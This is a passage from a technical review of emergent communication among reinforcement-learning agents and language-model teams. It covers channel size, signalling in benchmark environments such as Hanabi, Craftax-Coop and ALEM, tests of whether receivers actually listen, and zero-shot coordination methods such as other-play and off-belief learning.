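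The researchers let each agent stay silent or send a message of one, two or four bits, depending on what it saw. With eight slots, this worked better than any fixed message size.

| Slots in the channel | Digits named correctly | Average message size (bits) | Messages lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 97% | 2.68 | 0 |
| 32 | 94% | 2.16 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 92% | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.39 | 1.36 |

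Agents chose shorter messages on smaller channels. Even with four slots, where about a third of messages were lost, the agents did clearly better than without communication.

The size of a message also carried information. In one test, agents could choose the size of each message, but every bit in it was zero. They still did better than agents that learned the content of their messages but sent them at random sizes. Choosing among four sizes, including silence, is equivalent to choosing among four symbols, which can convey up to 2 bits when no message is lost.

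Letting agents choose their message size worked less well in a small traffic junction with up to five cars that could not see each other. The channel had 512 slots. Cars that always sent 32 bits avoided collisions in 87.4% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for cars that always sent 128 bits. Cars that chose between silence, 32 bits and 128 bits averaged 82.8%, with large differences between runs. With 128-bit messages, success rose to 97.0% on an unlimited channel, so the longer messages did badly on the shared channel because too many messages collided with each other.

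## Signals built into game and warehouse environments

The rules for signalling differ widely between published environments, and one popular warehouse simulator has no signals at all in its standard version.

### Symbols, hints and silent robots

The speaker-and-listener task comes from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of small tasks in which agents move around a plane. In another task from the set, four chasers pursue two other agents by default, and forests can hide agents from view. One chaser is the leader, which picks both a move and one of four symbols at each step. Farama's *Simple World Comm*, the documentation for this task, describes the leader's options as every pairing of the four symbols with five moves. That makes 20 pairs, although the documentation gives the total as 50. Farama lists the leader's message as an entry in the agents' observations.

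The task also has a continuous version, in which the leader's action is a list of nine numbers, one for each move and one for each symbol. Switching between the two versions changes how the leader controls its movement as well as how it communicates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using vectors instead of symbols.

Agents in the particle environment broadcast messages to all other agents, which receive them as part of their observations. MATE, an environment with a team of cameras, keeps messages separate from observations and lets an agent message a single teammate.

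In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back. Each robot sees only the three-by-three square around it, and each delivery earns a reward of 1. The simulator's documentation, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, lists communication as a configurable feature. But by default each robot has five actions, none of which sends a message. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists them as doing nothing, moving forward, rotating left, rotating right, and picking up or dropping a shelf.

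Scores from the standard warehouse therefore provide no evidence about signals. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared learning algorithms there and in other environments, and agents that learned independently were unexpectedly reliable, according to Agents Lab's *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*. The lab, which built the simulator, then got better results with a method in which robots learn from each other's experience during training and send no messages afterwards.

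An earlier warehouse experiment, reported in *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014), gave three robots two signals with no set meaning. The robots moved small and large boxes, and a robot could need help with a large one. In the plan the software produced, a robot sent signal 1 to ask for help at the first depot. The software worked out both when to send the signals and how to respond to them, so the robots did not have to learn a code.

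In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, and the team tries to play cards of each colour in order. On each turn, a player can play a card, spend one of the team's eight tokens on a hint, or discard a card to recover a token. A hint identifies every card of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. With five colours and five numbers, a player can choose from at most ten hints for each teammate, or 3.3 bits, and fewer if that hand lacks some colours or numbers.

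A hint in Hanabi therefore uses a turn and a token. Players cannot signal between turns. In JaxMARL, a library of multi-agent environments, agents waiting for their turn submit a dummy action. The rules fix what a hint literally means, but a team can add conventions, such as treating a hint about a single card as a request to play it. A partner who learned different conventions may misread the hint.

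### Asking for stone in Craftax-Coop

Craftax-Coop, which Al Omari and colleagues released in November 2025, puts three agents in a randomly generated world with nine levels. They gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. Each agent has its own role:

- The Miner is the only agent that can make pickaxes and torches or place stone.
- The Forager is the only one that can hunt animals for food, collect water and grow crops.
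- The Warrior does twice as much damage as the others and is the only one that can make stone swords or better.

These roles force the agents to trade. Mining stone takes a pickaxe, so a Warrior that needs stone for a sword has to get it from the Miner. The trade has three steps:

1. The Warrior spends a turn requesting stone.
2. The request appears in its teammates' observations for ten steps, next to information such as the Warrior's health and role.
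3. If the Miner has stone, it can spend a turn giving it to the Warrior within those ten steps, however far apart they are.

The Warrior can also ask for diamond, and the Forager has to share food and water to keep the other two alive.

In Craftax-Coop, agents can give a resource only to a teammate that has requested it, so a request affects what teammates can do as well as what they know. In the set-up of Foerster and colleagues, a signal changes only what others observe. Each request in Craftax-Coop also has a fixed meaning, so the agents do not have to agree on a code, but they still have to learn when to ask for a resource and when to respond.

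Because a request lasts for ten steps, the first trades can happen by accident much more often than if it lasted for one. An agent that picks at random from 60 actions chooses any particular one in 1.7% of steps, but it has about a 15% chance of choosing it at least once in ten steps.

Craftax-Coop has a narrow built-in communication channel, because agents send requests for resources as actions and receive them as observations. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, the paper by Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues that introduced ALEM, nevertheless describes Craftax-Coop as lacking an explicit channel. ALEM inherits Craftax-Coop's trading system and has requests for nine resources. If Craftax-Coop has the same nine, an agent has ten options, including silence, and each choice carries at most 3.3 bits.

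### Why the best traders did not earn the most

Al Omari and colleagues trained teams with three algorithms for a billion steps each, with three runs per algorithm. MAPPO trains a value network on all the agents' observations. In IPPO, each agent learns independently. PQN, a form of Q-learning, estimates the team's value by adding up the agents' individual values.

MAPPO's agents traded the most, followed by IPPO's and then PQN's. The Warrior learned to make stone swords mainly with MAPPO, less often with IPPO and never with PQN. Yet the three algorithms ended with similar returns. MAPPO learned fastest at first but ended with the lowest return.

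A team can trade more without earning more because it is rewarded only the first time each agent completes an achievement in an episode. Extra stone therefore adds reward only if it leads to a new achievement. Each trade also takes two turns, one for the request and one for the gift. A stone sword counts as one achievement for one agent, while the three agents together could earn up to 581 points.

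Trading stone also did little to prevent hunger and thirst, which killed most of the fully trained agents in the episodes that Al Omari and colleagues examined. When the researchers added 0.1 to the reward for every unit of food or water an agent gained and subtracted 0.1 for every unit it lost, MAPPO's return rose noticeably. The agents had evidently struggled to connect eating with survival many steps later. A communication channel alone cannot solve that problem, because a Warrior that has not learned the value of food has no reason to ask for any.

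MAPPO uses its extra information only during training, so the difference in trading must come from how the agents learned. One plausible reason is that MAPPO's value network receives the Warrior's request and the Miner's stone together, so it can rate a gift as good before the Warrior has made the sword. But centralized training alone is not enough to make agents trade, since PQN also combines the agents' values during training and its agents traded least.

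MAPPO came last, but this is weak evidence that it is the worse algorithm for this game, because there were only three runs and the returns were similar. The researchers took most of MAPPO's settings from work on the single-agent version and ran fewer copies of the environment in parallel to save memory, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Training MAPPO for another four billion steps raised its return by only 2% of the maximum, and the agents still reached the third level in fewer than 2% of episodes. They rarely got far enough to need the more complicated trades, such as diamonds for a better sword.

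All three algorithms had the same requests available, so comparing them does not show how much the channel contributed. Removing the requests would not show this either, because agents could then no longer trade.

### Four channels in ALEM

Tessera and colleagues released ALEM in June 2026 and revised the paper in November. ALEM builds on Craftax-Coop and adds tasks that agents must do together, such as mining, fighting and construction. In synchronous tasks, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. In handover tasks, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a time limit.

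Three difficulty settings control how closely the agents must coordinate. The second agent in a handover has 9 to 17 steps to finish on the easy setting and 3 to 6 on the hard setting. Roles are less strict than in Craftax-Coop because an agent can attempt another role's actions, though on the hard setting it succeeds only 10% of the time.

In ALEM, trained agents can broadcast a discrete message instead of taking another action. In the version with images, a coloured badge shows which message each teammate sent, and agents that stayed silent have no badge. The default is four "communication channels", and alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, a collection of 120 saved training results, uses four throughout. The four channels are most likely four different messages, although this isn't explicit in either source. If so, an agent can send at most 2.3 bits per step, counting silence as a fifth option.

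Such a channel is too small to specify a location on the map. Each agent sees an area of 9 by 11 squares, and identifying one of those 99 squares takes 6.6 bits. However, agents also receive information about their teammates, so a symbol could mean "come to where I am". In a synchronous task, an agent already beside the target could broadcast a cue and then act on the next step together with every agent that received it. Either code would fit in the channel, but Tessera and colleagues do not report whether the agents learned anything similar.

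ALEM's rewards may also discourage signalling. Its standard settings reward each agent separately, so it is not strictly a Dec-POMDP. An agent that uses a turn to tell its teammates about a distant target may receive no reward for doing so, whereas in Craftax-Coop it would share any reward the message led to.

Tessera and colleagues do not remove the trained agents' channel or change its size in any of their experiments. Their closest test measures how well hidden information about teammates predicts an agent's actions. This measure rose from 0.31 in a basic multi-agent version to 0.61 in ALEM's easy setting. Messages may account for some of the increase, but two agents could also act alike because they are fighting the same monster.

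Testing the channel would be fairly simple, because the number of channels is a setting in the training code and a billion training steps take less than two days on one graphics processor. The saved agents load only with the number of channels they were trained with, so each different number would need new training runs.

### Nearly equal scores for symbols and text

On the hard setting, agents trained for a billion steps earned 17.6% of the available coordination reward, or about 28 of 159 points. A team of three copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro earned nearly the same share, 17.5%, without any training in ALEM.

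This near-tie does not mean that four symbols are as good as text, because the two kinds of team differed in almost everything else.

| | Trained agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Probably one of four symbols, or silence | Up to 400 characters of text |
| Price of a message | The agent's turn | None |
| Preparation | A billion steps in ALEM | General training and a written guide to the game |
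| Observations | Arrays of numbers | Text, with instructions for nearby joint tasks |

Even if ordinary English carries only about one bit per character, an average Gemini message of 132 characters carries over 50 times as much information as a symbol or silence. Language models can also keep private notes of up to 1,000 characters, and they see their last eight turns.

When Tessera and colleagues continued training agents with the strongest algorithm to three billion steps on the hard setting, the agents' coordination reward was still rising at the end. After a billion steps, trained agents earned none of the reward for joint construction, averaged over the three difficulty settings, while Gemini earned 7% and every other language model earned at most 2%. Construction earns a reward only after a long chain of actions, which makes it hard to discover by trial and error.

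ALEM also comes with a hand-written centralized policy, which reads the whole map and chooses the actions of all three players. Tessera and colleagues wrote it to check how much of the maximum reward is attainable. The policy simulates its next move and looks for a better one if a player would get hurt. If it does better than the trained agents, the difference could come from full information, joint control, simulation or the hand-written rules.

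### What happened without text

Tessera and colleagues removed the language models' messages, notes and reasoning one at a time on the hard setting to see which helped the models coordinate. Gemini's reasoning can be reduced but not switched off. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that each team earned. "Base" covers everything that agents can do alone.

| Version | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: base |
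|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini lost 70% of its coordination reward, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, lost 57%. Their base rewards changed much less. This is good evidence that the models used messages mainly to work together, and it fits what they wrote.

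Tessera and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify the messages from about 2,400 steps across all three difficulty settings. In Gemini's messages, 39% mentioned a shared goal, 41% told a particular teammate what to do and 36% dealt with timing. The figures for Gemma were 31%, 31% and 22%. The classifier was fairly consistent when it reclassified some of the messages, but the researchers did not compare its labels with human labels.

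In one published example of a detailed message, a Gemini agent proposed that all three agents cut down a tree together. It gave the tree's coordinates and the side it would approach from, assigned positions to two other agents and told them to wait until everyone was ready. The message is labelled as coming from Agent 0, but Agent 0 is also one of the two agents given positions. Unless the label is wrong, the sender confused itself with Agent 1, which then received no position.

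Four symbols could replace the cue to start, but not the coordinates and positions. The drop in coordination without text therefore does not measure how much four symbols would help a language model, or how much trained agents would lose without their symbols. A more direct test would compare a Gemini team limited to four symbols with a silent team and one that can write freely.

Messages were also of little use when the models did not know how joint tasks worked. In another experiment, Gemma could send text but received no explanation of joint actions and no hints about which targets needed several agents. It earned 0.7% of the coordination reward with a detailed guide to the rest of the game and 1.8% with only a list of actions and achievements, compared with 3.8% when it had the rules and hints but no messages. Knowing the rules therefore mattered at least as much as messages for Gemma.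 Tessera and colleagues call communication the largest contributor to coordination, but they rank only messages, notes and reasoning.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also tested teams of different language models on the hard setting. One team had three Gemma models of different sizes, and another had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. Each mixed team's total score was within 0.1 percentage points of the average for uniform teams, each made up of three copies of one of its models. Adding a strong model therefore did not bring a team up to the level of three copies of that model.

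Although the totals were similar, mixing models improved progress on base tasks but lowered the coordination reward. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble because different models communicate and plan differently.

Both effects could occur even if the models understood each other perfectly. Suppose a strong agent does its part of a task 90% of the time, an average agent 60% and a weak agent 30%. A joint task for three agents succeeds only if all three do their part. For a base task, one agent is enough, because ALEM's score counts each achievement once per episode, no matter which agent completes it.

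| Team | Joint task: all three succeed | Base task: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong agents | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Three average agents | 0.216 | 0.936 |
| Three weak agents | 0.027 | 0.657 |
| Average of these three teams | 0.324 | 0.864 |
| One agent of each kind | 0.162 | 0.972 |

The mixed team does worse than average on joint tasks, because a strong agent cannot make up for a weak partner. It does better than average on base tasks, because it usually includes an agent that can do the job. This calculation leaves out communication, yet the results go in the same directions as in ALEM. To find out whether different models misunderstand each other, researchers could remove the messages from mixed teams as well. If misunderstandings are the problem, performance should drop less in mixed teams than in uniform ones.

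## Testing whether signals carry meaning and are used

A team's score can rise even when its agents' symbols have no effect, because the agents may have learned to move better or learned what their partners usually do. A regular pattern in the symbols doesn't prove communication either, since the receiver may ignore it. In the four-room corridor with equally likely rooms, any success rate reliably above one in four must come from the channel. But most tasks give agents other ways to coordinate, so an experimenter has to test the sender and the receiver separately.

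### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) formally defines positive signalling and positive listening, the two behaviours that Eccles and colleagues rewarded in training. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message it receives makes it behave differently than an empty message would.

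Both definitions are loose. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a "relatively weak demand". Even an untrained network would usually meet it, because almost any change in its input slightly changes its output. A survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), also counts a receiver as listening if it processes a message and disregards it. No test based on actions could detect such processing, so the narrower definition is more useful in experiments.

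Suppose a sender moves left or right, each half the time, and always sends A before moving left and B before moving right. The mutual information between its symbol and its next move is

½ log₂(½ / (½ × ½)) + ½ log₂(½ / (½ × ½)) = 1 bit,

the most that two equally likely moves allow. Now suppose the receiver goes left with probability 0.7 after A and also after B. Swapping the symbols changes nothing, so their causal effect is zero, although anyone who studied only the sender would find a perfect code.

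To measure this effect, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), the average over all symbols of the influence that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward. The experimenter holds a situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible symbol m in turn, and records the probability of each action a. The influence is

CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where p(m) is the weight of each symbol and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the symbols. The final figure is an average over many situations. If the receiver above went left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, and both symbols had equal weight, the influence would be about 0.15 bits.

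Lowe and colleagues tested agents on matrix games, in which two agents each choose among two, four or eight actions and a table gives each agent's reward for every combination. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol from an alphabet of four, six or ten. The agents' interests only partly overlapped, so these games are not Dec-POMDPs. When the reward tables stayed the same, the agents did not learn to signal. When every round had new random tables, each agent's symbols began to predict its next action.

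The researchers then changed the training in three ways. In one version, each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action, in natural-log units, and the average reward.

| Training | Information: 2, 4 and 8 actions | Reward: 2, 4 and 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20, 0.51, 0.54 | 1.43, 1.63, 1.12 |
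| Random symbols delivered | 0.20, 0.49, 0.60 | 1.42, 1.60, 1.13 |
| Symbol output left untrained | 0.17, 0.43, 0.69 | 1.39, 1.65, 1.07 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.03, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.41, 1.58, 1.12 |

Symbols predicted actions about as well when no partner ever received them as when one did, and the differences in reward were within the margin of error. Symbols predicted actions because the network computed both from the same hidden layers, which learned to separate situations by the action each one called for. A symbol output attached to those layers tends to produce different symbols for different actions, even if its own weights are random.

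The causal measure gave the same result. Changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The published averages, 1.408 and 2.303, are close to their minimums of 1.386 and 2.303. These minimums are the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, instead of the zero that the formula gives.

The agents had little reason to listen, because each could see both reward tables. A network trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without that agent's symbol. The experiments therefore show that a regular code can be a by-product of training, but not that this is common, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim that it is. Many systems use shared layers to produce symbols and actions, so it is worth checking whether a regular code is only a by-product.

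### What correlations can miss

A simple way to test whether the receiver uses the signals is to calculate the mutual information between the sender's symbols and the receiver's actions across episodes. Lowe and colleagues show that this can miss real communication. Suppose the sender always announces its move truthfully, and the receiver's best reply is to match it in half the rounds and do the opposite in the rest. The receiver uses every symbol, but across all rounds its actions are statistically unrelated to them.

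The same measure can also be high when the receiver ignores the message. If both agents see that the reward is on the left, the sender may send A and the receiver may walk left without using the message. In their summary of the measures, Lowe and colleagues rate a high value as sufficient evidence of listening, which is wrong in a case like this.

In a related test on their hunting task, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each predator's action from the messages it had received. Accuracy was highest for continuous messages, closely followed by strings of bits. But two predators that see the same prey may both turn towards it without using each other's messages. The system also weights incoming messages using the receiver's own observation, which gives the classifier another clue to the receiver's action.

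### Silencing, shuffling and replacing

Changing the messages avoids these problems, but the result depends on what replaces them. Suppose a team has learned a perfect code for the corridor whose rooms have unequal probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). The channel raises the best possible success rate by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.

| Change | Success rate | Apparent value of the channel |
|---|---|---|
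| Train a new team without a channel | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shuffle the symbols between episodes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Send all four symbols equally often at random | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Send an empty message the listener has never received | 0.10 to 0.40, if it still enters a room | 0.60 to 0.90 |

Replacing messages with shuffled or random symbols exaggerates the value of this channel because the listener still treats them as real messages. Results from an empty message are harder to interpret because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the original messages contained nothing useful. They therefore recommend training separate teams with and without a channel. But agents without a channel may find another way to coordinate, so equal scores do not prove that the team with a channel ignored its messages.

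*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested replacing messages with random values and with zeros, and performance fell in both cases. The test with random values is better evidence that the agents used the messages, because a one-hot message always contains a 1 and so the agents had never received all zeros.

Hill and colleagues fixed every message bit at 0 in a grid that both agents could see in full. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and they concluded that the agents were actively using their messages. If each figure came from 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so a drop of 0.8 points would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

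Shuffling keeps the messages realistic. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shuffles messages between agents in a path-finding task, so that each message no longer matches its sender. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied language models that pass internal vectors to each other. They used both silencing and messages from other problems to separate the effect of having any message from the effect of its content. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points. Messages from other problems raised it by 8.3 points, so the remaining 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 12.5) depended on having the right content.

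On school arithmetic problems, messages lowered the same model's accuracy by one point overall compared with no messages. Messages taken from other problems lowered it by 6.2 points, so having the right content recovered 5.2 points. Silencing the channel alone would have suggested that the messages hardly mattered.

A stricter test is to change the information the sender has. Gazzaev and colleagues swapped a fact that only one model had and checked whether the other model's answer changed to match. A receiver merely disrupted by a strange message might give a wrong answer, but would be unlikely to give the one that matches the new fact. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) applies the same idea to a channel with seven symbols, by changing the sender's state and checking whether the symbol it usually sends changes.

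The most direct test of whether a receiver is listening is to replace one symbol and see whether its behavior changes. However, causal influence of communication (CIC), as Lowe and colleagues calculated it, measures only the effect on the receiver's next action. If the listener in the corridor always starts with a step forward, CIC is zero for that step even if the symbol affects its later moves. Replacing a single symbol may also have little effect if the sender repeats its message at every step.

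Another weakness of the published formula is that it weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation. A sender with a perfect code always sends the same symbol in the same situation, so the formula gives zero even if the listener follows every symbol. Weighting all symbols equally solves this, and the reported minimum values suggest that the experiments did so. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening, but it is not necessary if the measure covers only one step or uses the sender's own probabilities. A large effect also need not be useful, and Eccles and colleagues objected to rewarding influence for the same reason.

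In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) built a game in which the tests agree. The sender sees one of two labels, and the receiver must identify the label from the message alone. Accuracy was 99.9% with the real symbols, 50.3% with shuffled ones and 50.0% with none.

In the first version of the game, the agents had no need to communicate because one fixed pair of actions was best whatever the sender saw. The redesigned game also seemed to fail at first, with accuracy at 50%, because training had updated the network only 79 times. A run with 12,500 updates succeeded.

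Liu also found that one estimate of mutual information was uninformative even though it reached its maximum of 1 bit. If almost every message in the data occurs only once, each one appears to predict its label perfectly, even if the messages are random. Comparing the estimate with one computed after randomly reassigning the messages reveals the problem.

### Foraging with four symbols

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that signal while they move in *From Grunts to Grammar* (later retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*). Two agents share a five-by-five grid. Each sees only the three-by-three area around it, and neither can see the other. At every step, each agent chooses one of five physical actions and one of four symbols, which its partner receives on the next step.

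In the first game, the grid holds two items with different scores, and each agent can see the score of only one. They must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. Success earns 1 plus a bonus for speed, and failure earns −1. In the second game, two items appear at different times while the agents are frozen. The agents must then collect the items in the order they appeared, and can exchange symbols only when they are next to each other.

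Each agent had its own network with memory and learned from reward alone using PPO, without shared weights, a central critic or gradients from its partner. Training lasted two billion steps, and each experiment had three runs. Agents trained in groups of 2 to 15 and were paired at random. Some groups also included self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself.

| Training | Similarity of messages | Success with partners | Success with a copy of itself |
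|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, with self-play | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Similarity compares the strings of symbols that two agents send from the same starting position, and identical strings score 1. Random strings of the same length would score at least 0.25 on average, so the first pair used clearly different codes. Each agent could apparently interpret its partner's code but not its own. Another possible reason that two copies of one agent failed together is that the original pair had learned different roles, such as leader and follower. With a third partner or self-play, the agents' codes became more alike and the problem almost disappeared.

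Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also give a proof that agents that work well together must have similar codes. However, they define the required similarity as the lowest similarity that any successful partner has, so the result follows from the definition and does not show how similar the codes must be.

The researchers looked for five properties of human language:

- **Interchangeability:** agents can understand the messages they produce, as the tests with copies show.
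- **Arbitrariness:** different codes can work equally well, as with the first pair.
- **Compositionality:** messages combine reusable parts. The measure was the correlation between how similar two messages are and how similar the items' scores and positions are. It was 0.31 in groups of three.
- **Displacement:** messages refer to things that are no longer visible. In the second game, classifiers could identify when and where an item had appeared from an agent's messages more often than by chance.
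- **Cultural transmission:** codes spread through a group. When 15 agents formed a ring and trained only with themselves and their two neighbours, similarity and success fell gradually with distance around the ring.

A correlation of 0.31 is modest evidence of compositionality, because the correlation also rises when agents use similar strings for similar situations, even if no symbol stands for a separate part of the meaning. The classifiers test only signalling, since they show what someone could learn from the messages but not how the partner used them.

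The best evidence of listening comes from a comparison with agents trained without a channel. The researchers used cases in which both items had high scores, because an agent that sees a very high or low score can often guess which item is better. Agents succeeded 85% of the time with symbols, 60% without symbols when they could see and respond to each other's movements, and 40% with neither. The channel therefore helped, but the researchers did not replace individual symbols to find out which ones changed the partner's behaviour.

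Increasing the alphabet from 4 symbols to 8, 16 or 32 had almost no effect on success with partners, which stayed between 97.2% and 97.8%. The compositionality score was lowest with 32 symbols. Four symbols over five steps can form 1,024 different strings, which may explain why the small alphabet was enough.

The learned behaviour depended heavily on the layout. In the first game, success fell from 96% to 33% on a nine-by-nine grid, and to 53% with one obstacle in the middle of the original grid. In the second game, one obstacle cut success from 97% to 28%. These tests changed navigation as well as communication, so the code itself may not have failed.

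### Are a few symbols easier to read?

*Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication* (2020) prefers discrete symbols partly because people may be able to link each one to an object or an action. It uses a matrix to show how strongly each of one agent's symbols is related to each of another agent's actions. With four symbols and five actions, the matrix has 20 entries. Messages made of 64 real numbers would have to be grouped before they could be tabulated this way.

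A table can still mislead if a symbol's meaning changes from one step to the next. Suppose a speaker names four equally likely rooms with two symbols in a row: AA for room 1, AB for room 2, BA for room 3 and BB for room 4. A means "room 1 or 2" at the first step and "room 1 or 3" at the second. A table that combines the steps would show A with room 1 half the time and with rooms 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, which is wrong for both steps. Each symbol would seem to carry only half a bit about the room, although the pair identifies it exactly.

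Foerster and colleagues could write out their three prisoners' code only as a day-by-day decision tree. In the foraging games, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues had to train classifiers on 3,500 strings of symbols to find out what the messages contained. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, the listener's network can produce a picture of what it predicts after each symbol, such as the top of the left or right corridor, but the picture also depends on the listener's current view.

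Anyone interpreting the signals may also need a separate dictionary for each agent. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) found real two-way communication between agents with equal roles, but the agents developed several separate codes.

Tests with people have given mixed results. Tucker and colleagues found that people could interpret unlabelled symbols in a game of identifying a target. Their agents had learned to place the symbols in a continuous space, so this result may not apply to arbitrary symbols. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) reports that agents trained to use discrete symbols, simple sentences or natural language often do worse with people than with each other. In Li and colleagues' study, the person who sent messages for one of the predators relied on a map of the agents' past observations. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*,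 Levy, Paradise and colleagues use machine translation to decipher agents' codes, which they consider hard to interpret.

Small alphabets have a clearer advantage in testing. With four symbols, an experimenter can give a receiver each one in the same situation and record every response. Nobody can try every vector of 64 real numbers, so the result depends on which vectors the experimenter substitutes for the original message. Zhang and Emu used four messages from other problems for each test. If agents have memory, even four symbols soon produce too many message histories to check, but it is still easy to test all four symbols at any one step.

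## New partners and changed conditions

If two teams separately learn perfect codes for the corridor with four equally likely rooms, a speaker from one team and a listener from the other will do no better on average than guessing. Two random one-to-one codes for K meanings agree on an average of 1/K of them, which is 25% for four meanings and 10% for ten.

Results vary a lot from pair to pair. Of the 24 possible codes, nine disagree with any given code on every room, eight agree with it on one room, six agree with it on two rooms, and only the code itself matches fully. With two symbols and two rooms, half of all pairs always succeed and the rest always fail.

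A listener can do worse by following the symbols of a partner it has not trained with than by ignoring them. If rooms 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the correct room, a listener that follows such a partner's symbols succeeds 25% of the time on average, while one that always walks to room 1 succeeds 40% of the time.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with unfamiliar partners. Researchers usually compare a self-play score, from agents that trained together, with a cross-play score, from agents that trained in separate runs of the same method.

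### Conventions that survive relabelling

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain their method with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but if agents that trained separately each do this, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without communicating.

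Other-play finds this solution by maximizing

E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where J is the expected return and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In every training episode, each agent plays under its own relabelling, so agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels.

In the corridor, the four symbols are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them and the listener learns to ignore them. This prevents misunderstandings between agents that have not trained together, but they still have no shared code.

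Hanabi's rules give new partners more to coordinate on. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 relabellings, one for each way to rearrange the five colours. The card numbers are not interchangeable, because the team must play them in order, so other-play agents can still use number hints to tell a partner to play a card.

The Hanabi score is the number of cards played successfully, up to 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. Agents trained with a self-play method called SAD scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with each other. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Adding a Hanabi-specific training task instead, in which agents predict whether their cards are playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65. Using both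 raised it to 22.07.

Twenty people from a board-game club then played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. This is good evidence that other-play removed some conventions that people could not follow.

Other-play needs a list of the relabellings in advance, and it leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. For example, if a speaker can send two symbols in a row, relabelling may turn AA into CC, but the two symbols still match, so two teams could attach opposite meanings to a matching pair and a mismatched pair. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in Hanabi, where one agent used hints about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

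In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) address this by learning a broader set of relabellings, which must preserve the expected return of the best policies but may change the game. For example, if one joint choice earns a point now and another earns it a step later, with no discounting, the two are equally good, so separately trained teams may settle on different ones. Training with the broader set improved coordination between agents that had not trained together.

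Tests of other-play usually pair agents that trained with the same software and differ only in their random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the software that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, using the cooperative card game Yokai. Pairs from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The similar scores are reassuring, but the comparison covered one game and left out 11 of the 22 versions because they played poorly even with their own partners.

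### Taking past signals literally

Off-belief learning prevents arbitrary codes by changing how agents interpret past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The new policy π₁ chooses actions as if everyone had followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on:

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / T).

Here Q is the expected return of action a after history h under those two assumptions, and T controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. If a random player hints that a card is green, its partner learns only that the card is green. Every training run with the same π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy.

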